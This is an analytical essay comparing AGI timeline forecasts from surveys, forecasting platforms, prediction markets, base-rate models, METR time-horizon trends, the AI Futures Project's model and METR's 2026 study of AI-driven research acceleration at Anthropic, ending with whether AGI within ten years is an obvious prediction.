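AI Impacts has repeatedly asked researchers when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. Most of the change came in the year after ChatGPT's release. Between 2016 and 2022 the date moved by only one year, even though language models had gone from writing broken sentences to passable essays.

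AI Impacts asked other respondents, picked at random, when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023 their median answer was 2116, 69 years later than the median answer about tasks. In 2022 the medians were 2164 for occupations and 2060 for tasks, a gap of 104 years.

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. Twice, the researchers gave a date for occupations that was decades later than their date for tasks.

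The order of the questions may explain the gap. People who got the version about occupations first considered particular jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and had to think of one that machines would take over especially late. That probably made them think of obstacles that the phrase "every task" doesn't bring to mind. The later date might be better considered as a result, or it might come from dwelling on a few hard cases. A newspaper could use the same survey to report either 2047 or 2116 as the date AI researchers expect, depending on which version of the question it chose.

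In 2023 the researchers gave machines a 10% chance of doing every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A straight line between those points gives a rough estimate of 30% by the end of 2036. When asked about occupations instead of tasks, they did not reach 10% until 2037. They answered both questions on the assumption that scientific progress would continue without major disruption, so the chance without that assumption should be somewhat lower.

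### The LEAP panel

In April and May 2026, LEAP's experts gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, and their median arrival year was 2050 if it does arrive. Those answers imply a chance of about 40% by 2050 and 20% by 2039, so the chance by the end of 2036 must be lower.

Such products of medians can be off. Suppose three panelists give 40%, 80% and 90% for AGI before 2100 and, if it arrives, 90%, 50% and 20% for its arriving by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each panelist's own two numbers gives 36%, 40% and 18%, and the median of those is 36%. Different numbers could push the error the other way, but it would have to be very large to bring LEAP's figure near the Metaculus one.

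Unlike Metaculus, LEAP can also measure whether the same people have changed their minds. In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, its participants predicted how much AI will have affected society by 2040, on a ten-point scale where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

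That is a small change for nine months in which AI systems improved a great deal. Nearly three-quarters of the participants stayed within one point of their first answer. Another 15% of participants moved up by more than that, and 11% moved down, concluding that AI would matter considerably less than they had thought. The swings on Metaculus over the same period may therefore be due in large part to changes in who was forecasting.

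### Market prices

Because a market's deadline is fixed, changes in its price are easier to interpret than changes in a median forecast date. The price should fall as the deadline approaches if nothing happens, so a rise means traders have become more confident that AGI will arrive by then.

Prices on AGI announcements rose slightly in the first half of 2026. TechBullion reports that Kalshi's price for OpenAI reaching AGI by 2030 was 40% in January, and Solflare showed it at 44% on 3 April. Polymarket's price for OpenAI announcing AGI before 2027 was 12% in early June, up from the 9% TechBullion gives for earlier in the year.

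Manifold's prices went the other way. Traders gave AGI before 2028 a 34% chance in April 2025, but Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2028?* was at 15% in May 2026. The passage of time explains part of the fall. In April 2025 the traders had put about 10% on AGI arriving by May 2026, and because it didn't, the chance of AGI before 2028 should have fallen to about 27%. The further fall to 15% needs another explanation.

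Traders may have come to expect a stricter judge. The markets describe AGI as able to learn quickly and from experience, much as a human does, but specify no test. Their creator deleted his account, and moderators proposed settling them with a Turing test. Several traders objected that this would drop the requirement about learning, which they considered the most important part. On Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2027?*, an account that presents itself as a group of AI agents argued that the gap between such agents and AGI was still "enormous" because they lacked persistent learning. In the same discussion, another trader linked to a February 2026 *Nature* article arguing that AI already had human-level intelligence.

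The Manifold series also has a more basic flaw, which is that its prices can contradict each other. In April 2025 the price was 79% for AGI before 2038 and 78% for AGI before 2039, although anything that happens before 2038 also happens before 2039. A trader could have profited from the difference, but only by locking up play money for more than a decade to gain about one percent.

### What a revision shows

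Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by the end of 2036 a 40% chance but expects to say 60% a year from now. She must already have some reason for the higher figure, so she should raise her forecast now. A coherent forecaster's current probability equals the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each. She can expect to revise her forecast, but not to raise or lower it on average.

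This rule applies to the probability of an event by a fixed deadline, but not to median dates, which can move later year after year without anyone making a mistake.

A forecaster might think that AGI has a constant 5% chance of arriving in any year, provided it hasn't arrived already. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after n years is then 0.95ⁿ. This falls to one half when n is about 13.5, so her median at the end of 2026 is the middle of 2040. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2036, her median will be the middle of 2050. Her view of the world won't have changed and nothing will have happened to refute it, even though critics could rightly say that AGI has been 13.5 years away for a decade.

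Her forecast for the ten years to December 2036 is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

There is a 5% chance that AGI will have arrived after one year, in which case her probability will be 100%. Otherwise, her probability will be about 37%, with nine years remaining. The weighted average of the two is 40%, as the rule requires. She knows in advance that her median date will move later each year that AGI doesn't arrive, and will move to the present if it does.

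The "weakly general" median behaved much like this from December 2024 to July 2026, when it was always between 20 and 25 months ahead. A forecaster who gave the event a constant chance of about 29% a year would report a median in that range. In October 2026 the median was only ten months ahead, which no constant chance can explain, so the forecasters had changed their minds.

A receding date can still be a sign of error if the forecaster was confident. If someone gave AGI a 90% chance of arriving within twenty years, and made the same forecast three times at twenty-year intervals, her own probabilities would imply only a one in a thousand chance of being wrong all three times. Simon's and Minsky's forecasts can't be tested this way because they gave no probabilities. Even the constant 5% a year fails if it starts early enough. From 1957 to 2026 it gives only a 3% chance of no AGI, so 5% a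 year was almost certainly too high for most of that period, although the chance could well be higher now.

The fixed-deadline column in the Metaculus table is therefore the right place to look for a predictable direction. On the harder question, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 went from 61% to 71%, 57%, 62% and just over 75%. It rose three times and fell once, which is compatible with coherent forecasting. The swings aren't obviously too large either. If p is the current probability, p(1 − p) measures the forecaster's remaining uncertainty, and a coherent forecaster's squared changes in p should add up, on average, to the fall in that uncertainty. Here the squared changes add up to about 0.05, and the uncertainty fell by between 0.05 and 0.06. But five readings are a small sample, and daily data would probably show more movement.

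The forecasts from researchers in AI Impacts' surveys look less coherent. Their date has moved earlier in each new survey, although the passing of time alone should have pushed it later. This trend doesn't justify concluding that the next survey will give a date in the 2030s, because if that shift were predictable, the researchers could have predicted it too and adjusted their forecasts already. Nearly all of the change also came in the two surveys after ChatGPT, so it may be a slow reaction to one surprise.

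80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded in July 2026, describes the gap between tidy test problems and messy real work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. Its examples of attempts to measure the gap include experiments in which AI systems manage a real café and a shop. Forecast dates should move earlier if such experiments soon go well, and later if they keep going badly while test scores rise.

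### The chance of AGI by the end of 2036

To compare these groups' forecasts, we need a common deadline as well as their definitions. The AI Futures Project isn't in the table below because it forecasts other milestones, such as a superhuman AI researcher, which Zvi says its members now expect in 2027. The Kalshi contracts have earlier deadlines, so their prices are rough lower limits on the probability of AGI by the common deadline.

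| Group | What has to happen | Date of forecast | Chance by end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, easier question | One system passes four tests, mostly of language and mathematics | October 2026 | Well over 75% (75% by November 2029) |
| Metaculus, harder question | One system passes four harder tests, including a robotic one | October 2026 | Just over 75% |
| Manifold series | AI with human-like general ability, with no set test | April 2025 | 78% |
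| Kalshi, any company | A company announces that it has AGI | June 2026 | At least 73% (price for "before 2031") |
| Kalshi, OpenAI | OpenAI announces that it has AGI | April 2026 | At least 44% (price for "before 2030") |
| AI Impacts, tasks | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | December 2024 | Under 50% (median 2042) |
| AI Impacts, tasks | The same | 2023 | About 30% |
| AI Impacts, occupations | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2023 | About 10% |
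| LEAP experts | Most of the panel agrees that AI outperforms strong professionals in every office occupation | April–May 2026 | Under 20% |
| *State of AI Report* | "AGI", undefined | October 2026 | None stated (predicts 2027) |

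## How an AGI date is derived from base rates, trends and models

The forecasts for AGI by the end of 2036 range from about 10% to nearly 80%, and a group's median doesn't show how its members made their forecasts. People who publish their reasoning usually count the years in which nobody has built AGI, extend a trend in what AI can do, or model how AI might speed up its own development.

### Base rates

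AGI has never arrived, so there is no past frequency to use. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for such cases. If something has failed to happen in n trials, the chance that it happens in the next one is 1/(n + 2), and the chance that it happens at least once in the next m trials is

m / (n + m + 1).

AI research got its name at a workshop in 1956, and researchers have gone 70 years since then without building AGI. If each year counts as one trial, Laplace's rule of succession gives a chance of 10/81, or about 12%, that AGI arrives in the next ten years.

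Laplace's rule assumes that before the first trial one has no idea how likely success is. Applied to AGI, with each year of research as a trial, it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance in the first ten. Even the optimists of the 1950s didn't expect AGI within a year. The answer also depends on when one starts counting. Someone who thinks serious attempts began in 2012, when neural networks started winning image-recognition contests, counts only 14 years of failure and gets a 40% chance of AGI in the next ten years.

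Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, dealt with this problem in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). He kept Laplace's way of learning from failure but replaced the 50% starting point with a probability, p, for the first year. The chance of success in the next m years is then

m / (1/p + n + m − 1).

Setting p to 1/2 gives Laplace's rule again. To find a more sensible value, Davidson looked at how often people had succeeded at comparable things, such as building an ambitious technology that a whole field was working on, or proving a famous mathematical conjecture. He settled on a range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, with 1 in 300 in the middle. For the next ten years, the formula gives:

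| Chance in the first year | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 12% | 40% |
| 1 in 100 | 5.6% | 8.1% |
| 1 in 300 | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 1.0% |

If the starting chance is 1 in 300 per year, 70 years of failure lower it only to 1 in 370, so the chance over ten years is roughly ten times the first guess. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on which comparison sets the starting chance, and people can reasonably disagree about whether AGI is more like a hard conjecture or an expensive engineering project.

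Counting calendar years also treats 1975 and 2025 as equally good opportunities, although far more people were working on AI in 2025 and they had vastly better computers. Davidson therefore tried other definitions of a trial, including a 1% increase in all the research effort so far and a 1% increase in the computation used for the largest training run. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that this computation had been growing four to five times a year since 2010. At 4.5 times, a year contains about 150 computation trials, compared with about 40 if computation grew by 50% a year.

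With these changes, Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036 was about 8%, and he considered anything from 1% to 18% plausible. He made the estimate in 2021, so it covered about 15 years instead of ten.

Even this version leaves out what AI systems can do, so it would give the same result if all the computing had produced nothing useful. Davidson meant it as a starting point for people to revise in light of other evidence. By Bayes' rule, getting from 2.6% to 50% requires evidence that is 37 times as likely if AGI is coming within ten years as if it isn't. Starting from Laplace's 12%, evidence that is seven times as likely is enough. Most of the argument about AGI dates is over whether progress in AI since 2021 is evidence that strong.

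### Extending a trend

METR's time horizons are the most popular trend to extend. If h is the present horizon, H the horizon that AGI would need and D the time the horizon takes to double, then

time to AGI = D × log₂(H/h).

A trend forecast can start from a time horizon of 16 hours at 50% success, about the longest that METR's tasks can measure, and set a target of one working year, or 2,000 hours. The horizon must grow 125-fold, which takes about seven doublings. That would take 28 months if each doubling takes four months, or 49 months if each takes seven, METR's original estimate for 2019 to 2024. Either way, the horizon would reach a working year well before December 2036. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* concludes more cautiously that AI agents may match human researchers on months-long projects in under a decade if recent trends hold.

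The calculation assumes that the doubling time stays at four months. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% longer than the one before, seven doublings take 38 months instead of 28. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, they take 21 months. In that case the doubling times never add up to more than 40 months, however many doublings there are, so the horizon becomes infinite in a little over three years. Forecasters who expect doublings to speed up like this can agree with those who expect a steady rate about every measurement so far and still disagree about the next five years.

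The extrapolation also assumes that AGI needs a horizon of one working year, but nobody knows what horizon it needs. Because the growth is exponential, a target of ten working years would add only 3.3 doublings, which take 13 months at the faster rate and 23 at the slower. The error is much larger if AGI needs some ability that the tasks don't involve, because then no horizon is long enough.

The choice of success rate matters in a similar way. METR first measured the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, a record, but its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The two figures are more than three doublings apart. The 80% horizon was about the same as for older models, so by that measure there was little or no progress.

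Finally, extrapolating from METR's tasks to AGI assumes that they represent real work. Most are well-defined software tasks that a program can grade, but researchers also choose what to work on and decide whether a strange result is a discovery or a bug.

An earlier forecast of this kind shows how much depends on the growth rate. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, used comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI system that could transform the economy. She then extended the trends in spending, the price of computing and the efficiency of algorithms to see when somebody could afford it. According to a retrospective quoted in a reader's comment on Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading of *AI 2027*, both her forecast and Davidson's later compute model came close on spending and prices, but algorithms improved by 200% a year instead of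 the forecast 30%. Over five years, algorithms become 3.7 times as efficient at 30% a year and 243 times at 200%. Cotra had taken her rate mainly from one paper about an image-recognition task.

### The AI Futures Project's model

A trend line treats AI progress as something that happens at its own pace. The AI Futures Project's model lets the pace change, because AI systems that write code and run experiments also help to build their successors. It has several milestones:

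- **Automated coder:** an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI researcher:** the company would prefer its automated researchers to the best human researchers working without AI.
- **Top-expert-dominating AI:** AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is what the group means by AGI.

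Progress in the model comes from "effective compute", the computation used in training multiplied by software efficiency. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more of the coding and gets better at "research taste", the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. Both make software improve faster, which raises effective compute further. The group runs many simulations with different assumptions and reports the share in which each milestone arrives by a given date.

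The model requires an estimate of how much effective compute an automated coder needs. Until the summer of 2026, this estimate was based on time horizons. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5, partly because new models had stayed on METR's faster trend. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, lowering the required horizon alone brings the date forward by about six months.

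By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had become dissatisfied with this method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they doubted that any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder, and added AI companies' revenue and coding uplift as inputs. They preferred coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they assumed that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If U is the present uplift and U* the uplift of an automated coder, the wait is

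D × log₂((U* − 1)/(U − 1)).

Kokotajlo guessed a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20. Reaching the target takes about 4.2 doublings (log₂ 19), or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

The present uplift is hard to measure. In early 2025 METR found that experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools than without them. In a follow-up, METR (2026) found some speed-up, which Lifland and colleagues give as 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR called this very weak evidence of the size of the change. It had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. In April 2026, Anthropic's employees told the company that its Mythos Preview model made them four times as productive. Kokotajlo's formula gives October 2029 if the present uplift is 1.1 and September 2027 if it is 4.

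The employee surveys also feed into the doubling time. The reported figure rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would mean a doubling every two months. But the comparison is rough, because the earlier figure was the median of 30 heavy users of Claude Code and the later one was a geometric average from a different survey. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks what the survey question was and how long people spent answering it. Kokotajlo allowed for some of this by using a doubling time of five months.

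All three inputs gave similar dates for the automated coder, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for more confidence. It is a fairly weak reason, because the three methods make the same assumptions about how fast effective compute is growing and each relies on a guess about what level an automated coder corresponds to. The AI Futures Project also acknowledged that its members might have chosen values that confirmed what they already believed, and that Lifland had looked at results from the simple uplift formula before choosing his own values.

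The members adjusted the model's results. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for possible shortages of training data and for unknown mistakes. He had made the same allowance for mistakes with the group's previous model, and it proved correct. Halstead cut the model's chance of an automated coder by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. The group also said in August that its forecasts assume AI companies go as fast as they technically can, so a government slowdown wouldn't prove the forecasts wrong.

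| Median date for the automated coder | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

The medians don't show how unsure some forecasters were. In August, the middle 80% of Lifland's forecast ran from June 2027 to October 2070, while Kokotajlo's ended in April 2030.

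### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The group's forecasts changed much more in November, after METR spent 11 weeks studying how fast Anthropic was improving its models. METR's researchers interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing and staff, and internal surveys. They concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

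The figure of two relies heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been gaining points 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause. It attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research, though it thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025.

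Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. It may fall because Anthropic was catching up with its competitors for part of this time, and a company that is catching up can improve quickly by learning what others have already worked out. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. METR gave little weight to informal Slack polls in which employees said that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast.

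Outsiders can't check most of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the material was commercially sensitive and could help others go faster too. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), critics also pointed out that METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation. METR doesn't take payment from the companies it studies, but Anthropic decides what METR sees.

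METR published some conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic, which makes it less likely that METR was simply repeating what the company wanted people to hear. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold for automated research. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also said Anthropic's public risk report had understated the acceleration.

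### The November update

Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. In August, Kokotajlo's median for this milestone had been the end of 2028, and Lifland's around 2030. The update also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

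They read METR's estimates as meaning that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Taking 80% of the extra 0.9 in the index result gives about the same figure. Making progress 1.7 times as fast is a much larger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on computing and on how long experiments take, and faster staff don't speed those up.

The group then estimated when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive in several ways:

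| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds them up | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Davidson, in which better software alone can keep speeding up progress | 2027 |
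| Keep only those runs of the full model in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times by November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method produces the earliest date and shows most clearly what went wrong. The group itself says that in August even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. To get the February date, the group discarded the great majority of its simulations and kept those that had looked very unlikely three months earlier. When it also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates became later, because progress then has to accelerate less sharply.

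A surprise of that size could mean that the unlikely settings are correct, that the model lacks something important, or that METR's estimate is too high. Filtering the simulations makes sense only if the unlikely settings are correct. Lifland and colleagues looked into what had gone wrong with the model but reached no firm conclusion.

The third explanation deserves more weight than the update gives it. Someone who really believed there was a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more would have to consider METR's evidence at least 24 times as likely under such a speed-up as under a smaller one before thinking it more likely than not. The evidence seems unlikely to be that strong, since it is mostly redacted and METR's estimate ranges from 1.3 to 3. If the true acceleration is 1.3 and AI accounts for 80% of it, AI is speeding up progress by a factor of only 1.24. According to Zvi, Ryan Greenblatt,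 a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for 2026, so the low end of METR's range would not have surprised him.

But the 4% was open to doubt from the start, because the model was new and the group had little data to fit it to. Zvi wasn't surprised by METR's result, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying similar things for months, and he thought people who were surprised had been ignoring them. He also thought some people were now overreacting. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

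### Naam's objection

Ramez Naam thinks these forecasts start from too high an estimate of what AI can do, because its 80% horizon on real work (the length of task it can complete 80% of the time) is only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he calculates that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimates the length of real tasks AI can do by a factor of more than 100.

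A 16-minute horizon must grow by a factor of 7,500 to reach a working year of 2,000 hours. That is about 13 doublings, compared with seven from a 16-hour horizon. Thirteen doublings take a little over four years at four months each, and seven and a half years at seven months each. They take more than ten years only if each doubling takes more than about nine months. Starting from Google's nine minutes adds less than one doubling.

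These waits aren't directly comparable with the earlier 28 and 49 months. Naam's figures are for completing a year-long project with 80% success, which is harder than the 50% success used earlier. METR also bases its task lengths on people who are new to a project, which makes those lengths greater.

A lower starting point therefore delays AGI by a few years, and only slower growth could push it beyond 2036. Naam says growth is also slower, based on OpenAI's figures for June to October 2026.

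Four months is a short time to measure this growth, however. In that time, a horizon that doubles every four months would grow by 100%, and one that doubles every seven months by 49%. One that doubles every nine and a quarter months, the rate at which it would reach a working year in ten years, would grow by 35%. Figures like OpenAI's could rule out the fastest of these rates fairly quickly, but distinguishing 49% from 35% would take cleaner data.

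The AI Futures Project had already answered part of the objection in August, when it stopped relying on time horizons alone. METR's findings also fit with Naam's better than they first seem to. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, and less by working fully autonomously. An assistant that can be trusted with only 16 minutes of work at a time can still save a researcher many hours a week if she checks its results and gives it the next task. Naam's figures are a stronger objection to the next step in the forecasts, in which AI does the research on its own.

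Naam also thinks it is irresponsible of Anthropic to claim such rapid acceleration without releasing anything as detailed as the monthly success rates by task length that OpenAI publishes.

### Compute, power, data and money after 2028

Every method that extends a trend assumes that AI companies can keep getting the inputs that produced it. METR saw no shortage of computing, data or ideas for better algorithms that would stop progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months. But it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the investigation and wasn't confident. Anthropic redacted the analysis, and it covers only one year of the ten.

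Money is the easiest limit to calculate. Revenue helps pay for computing. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing 8 times a year in 2026. Even at the slowest of those rates, the annualised $100 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached by July would pass 1% of the world economy (roughly $120 trillion) in the autumn of 2028 and equal all of it in 2032. At 8 times a year, it would equal the world economy before 2030. Revenue growth therefore has to slow a lot within the ten years, unless AI first makes the world economy grow faster than it ever has. The AI Futures Project expects a slowdown too, and used five to seven times a year as Anthropic's present growth rate even though the company had been growing tenfold.

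Investors can pay for computing before the revenue arrives, so physical limits are a separate constraint. Epoch AI's August 2024 estimate of those limits is still the most thorough public one. Its researchers looked at electricity, chip production, training data and the delays in moving data between chips, and concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be feasible by 2030. That is around 10,000 times as much computing as GPT-4 needed, and close to what continued fourfold annual growth would give. Power was the tightest limit, followed by chips. The researchers added that someone would have to be willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. Their estimate supports fast growth until about 2030 but gives no reason to expect it afterwards, when each further year at that rate would need four times as much computing again.

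Text is scarcer. Epoch AI also estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the public stock of human writing between 2026 and 2032. Companies now train models on problems whose answers a program can check, and on text that other models write. This works well for mathematics and code, but nobody has shown that it works as well for tasks where people disagree about what a good answer is, which make up much of what AGI would have to do. Lifland guessed that including data in the AI Futures model would make its dates a bit later.

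A slowdown in computing would slow the growth of effective compute, which combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of algorithms. Suppose that computation grows 4.5 times a year and that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the rate in the retrospective on Cotra's estimate. Effective compute then grows 13.5 times a year. If growth in computation fell to 1.5 times a year and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, effective compute would grow 4.5 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, that is 58% of the earlier pace, so a horizon that had been doubling every four months would double about every seven.

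If the horizon starts at Naam's 16 minutes in October 2026 and doubles every four months until the end of 2028, then every seven months after that, it would reach a working year in the second half of 2032. But algorithms would probably improve more slowly as well, because researchers need computing power for their experiments. If the horizon took a year to double after 2028, the date would be the spring of 2035. Both dates depend on doublings every four months until the end of 2028, which OpenAI's figures since June already make doubtful.

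## Whether AGI within ten years is an obvious or a well-founded prediction

In a 2026 interview, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it "extremely clear" that AGI would arrive within the next couple of years, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. Answers from LEAP's experts that year imply a chance of less than 20% by the end of 2036. If AGI arrives in 2028, Brockman's prediction will have been correct, but that wouldn't show that anyone had good enough evidence in 2026 to call it clear.

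### Three standards

A prediction about AGI can be:

- **Obvious**, if no informed and competent person could reasonably doubt it. The astronomers' prediction of a total solar eclipse on 20 March 2034 qualifies.
- **Well-founded**, if it gives a probability that follows from evidence, by a method with some record of accuracy.
- **Correct**, if the event happens by the deadline.

A forecast can be well-founded without being obvious. If a well-calibrated weather service gives a 60% chance of rain, its forecast is well-founded. Leaving an umbrella at home is still a reasonable risk, and a dry day wouldn't show that the service had made a mistake.

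A confident prediction can also prove correct without having been well-founded. In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. On 31 August 2026 he wrote that AI would do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027 (Marcus, 2026, *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*). If Musk keeps moving the date and AGI eventually arrives, his last prediction will be correct. That would not be evidence that his method is sound, because anyone who always said "next year or the year after" would eventually be right too.

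To make "obvious" easier to test, we can define an obvious prediction as one that every reasonable, informed person would give a probability of at least 95%. The threshold is a convention, and 90% would lead to the same conclusions here.

An event can obviously have a real chance of happening even when it isn't obvious that it will happen. Zvi thinks that anyone who gives superintelligence no significant chance of arriving in 2027 is making "a clear mistake", yet he thinks even a superhuman AI researcher probably won't exist by then. People who call near-term AGI obvious sometimes mean only that it obviously has a real chance of happening.

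### The case for "obvious"

Someone who considers AGI by December 2036 obvious has to accept four premises:

1. AI capabilities are rising fast.
2. They will keep rising.
3. The rise leads to AGI, as the forecaster defines it.
4. Nothing stops it.

If each premise has a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is 0.9⁴, or 66%. For the total to reach 95%, each would need a chance of almost 99%. This calculation slightly understates the chance of AGI, because AGI could arrive even if one premise fails. For example, progress in language models might stall in 2029, and a different method might succeed in 2034. But these other routes would have to be very likely to succeed to raise the total from 66% to 95%.

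The first premise is the strongest. In July 2025, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few people to foresee AI's recent successes in mathematics. Todd recalls that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026.

Marcus replies that tests and mathematics are a poor guide to progress in other areas. At the end of 2024 he set ten challenges for AI, such as following the plot of a new film, and in September 2026 he judged that it had still met "approximately zero" of them. He also points to new estimates from the San Francisco Federal Reserve that show little productivity growth. His count deserves some suspicion because he has a public bet on the result. The productivity figures are better evidence, and they fit Naam's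 finding that the tasks AI can handle are much shorter in real work than on benchmarks. Rapid progress across the economy is less obvious than rapid progress on tests and in software, which is about as close to obvious as anything in this debate.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is a prominent defender of the second premise. According to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026), he said in December 2026 that progress had accelerated during the year and that he expected it to accelerate again in 2027. His forecast covers only one of the ten years. In September 2026 he told an interviewer that a year before, he "did not think" the world was on a short path to superintelligence. Such a path can't have been obvious in 2025 if the head of OpenAI didn't see it.

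Marcus objects to this premise, arguing that scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing power, are only observed regularities. So was Moore's law, the old trend in computer chips, which he says ran out. He made this argument in October 2025 and cited two disappointing models, Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5. The next year's models improved quickly, so his examples are now much weaker evidence, but he is right that a trend can end.

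According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the trend's recent acceleration. AI companies can't keep multiplying their spending at the present rate until 2036. However, even much slower progress could be enough to reach AGI within ten years. The second premise is therefore probable, though well short of 99% certain.

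### Whether the rise leads to AGI

The third premise is the weakest, and its defenders disagree. Brockman thinks that text models can go all the way to AGI and that OpenAI has "definitively answered" the question (Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*). The Decoder reports that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, argue that language models alone won't reach human-level intelligence.

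Hassabis nevertheless expects AGI by about 2028 or 2029. In an April 2026 interview he listed what was missing: AI systems don't keep learning from new experience, they lose track of details in long tasks, and they still make basic errors of logic (Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026)). So he must expect researchers to solve all of these problems within about three years. They may well do so, but nobody can predict this from a trend in test scores, which doesn't show when someone will have a new idea.

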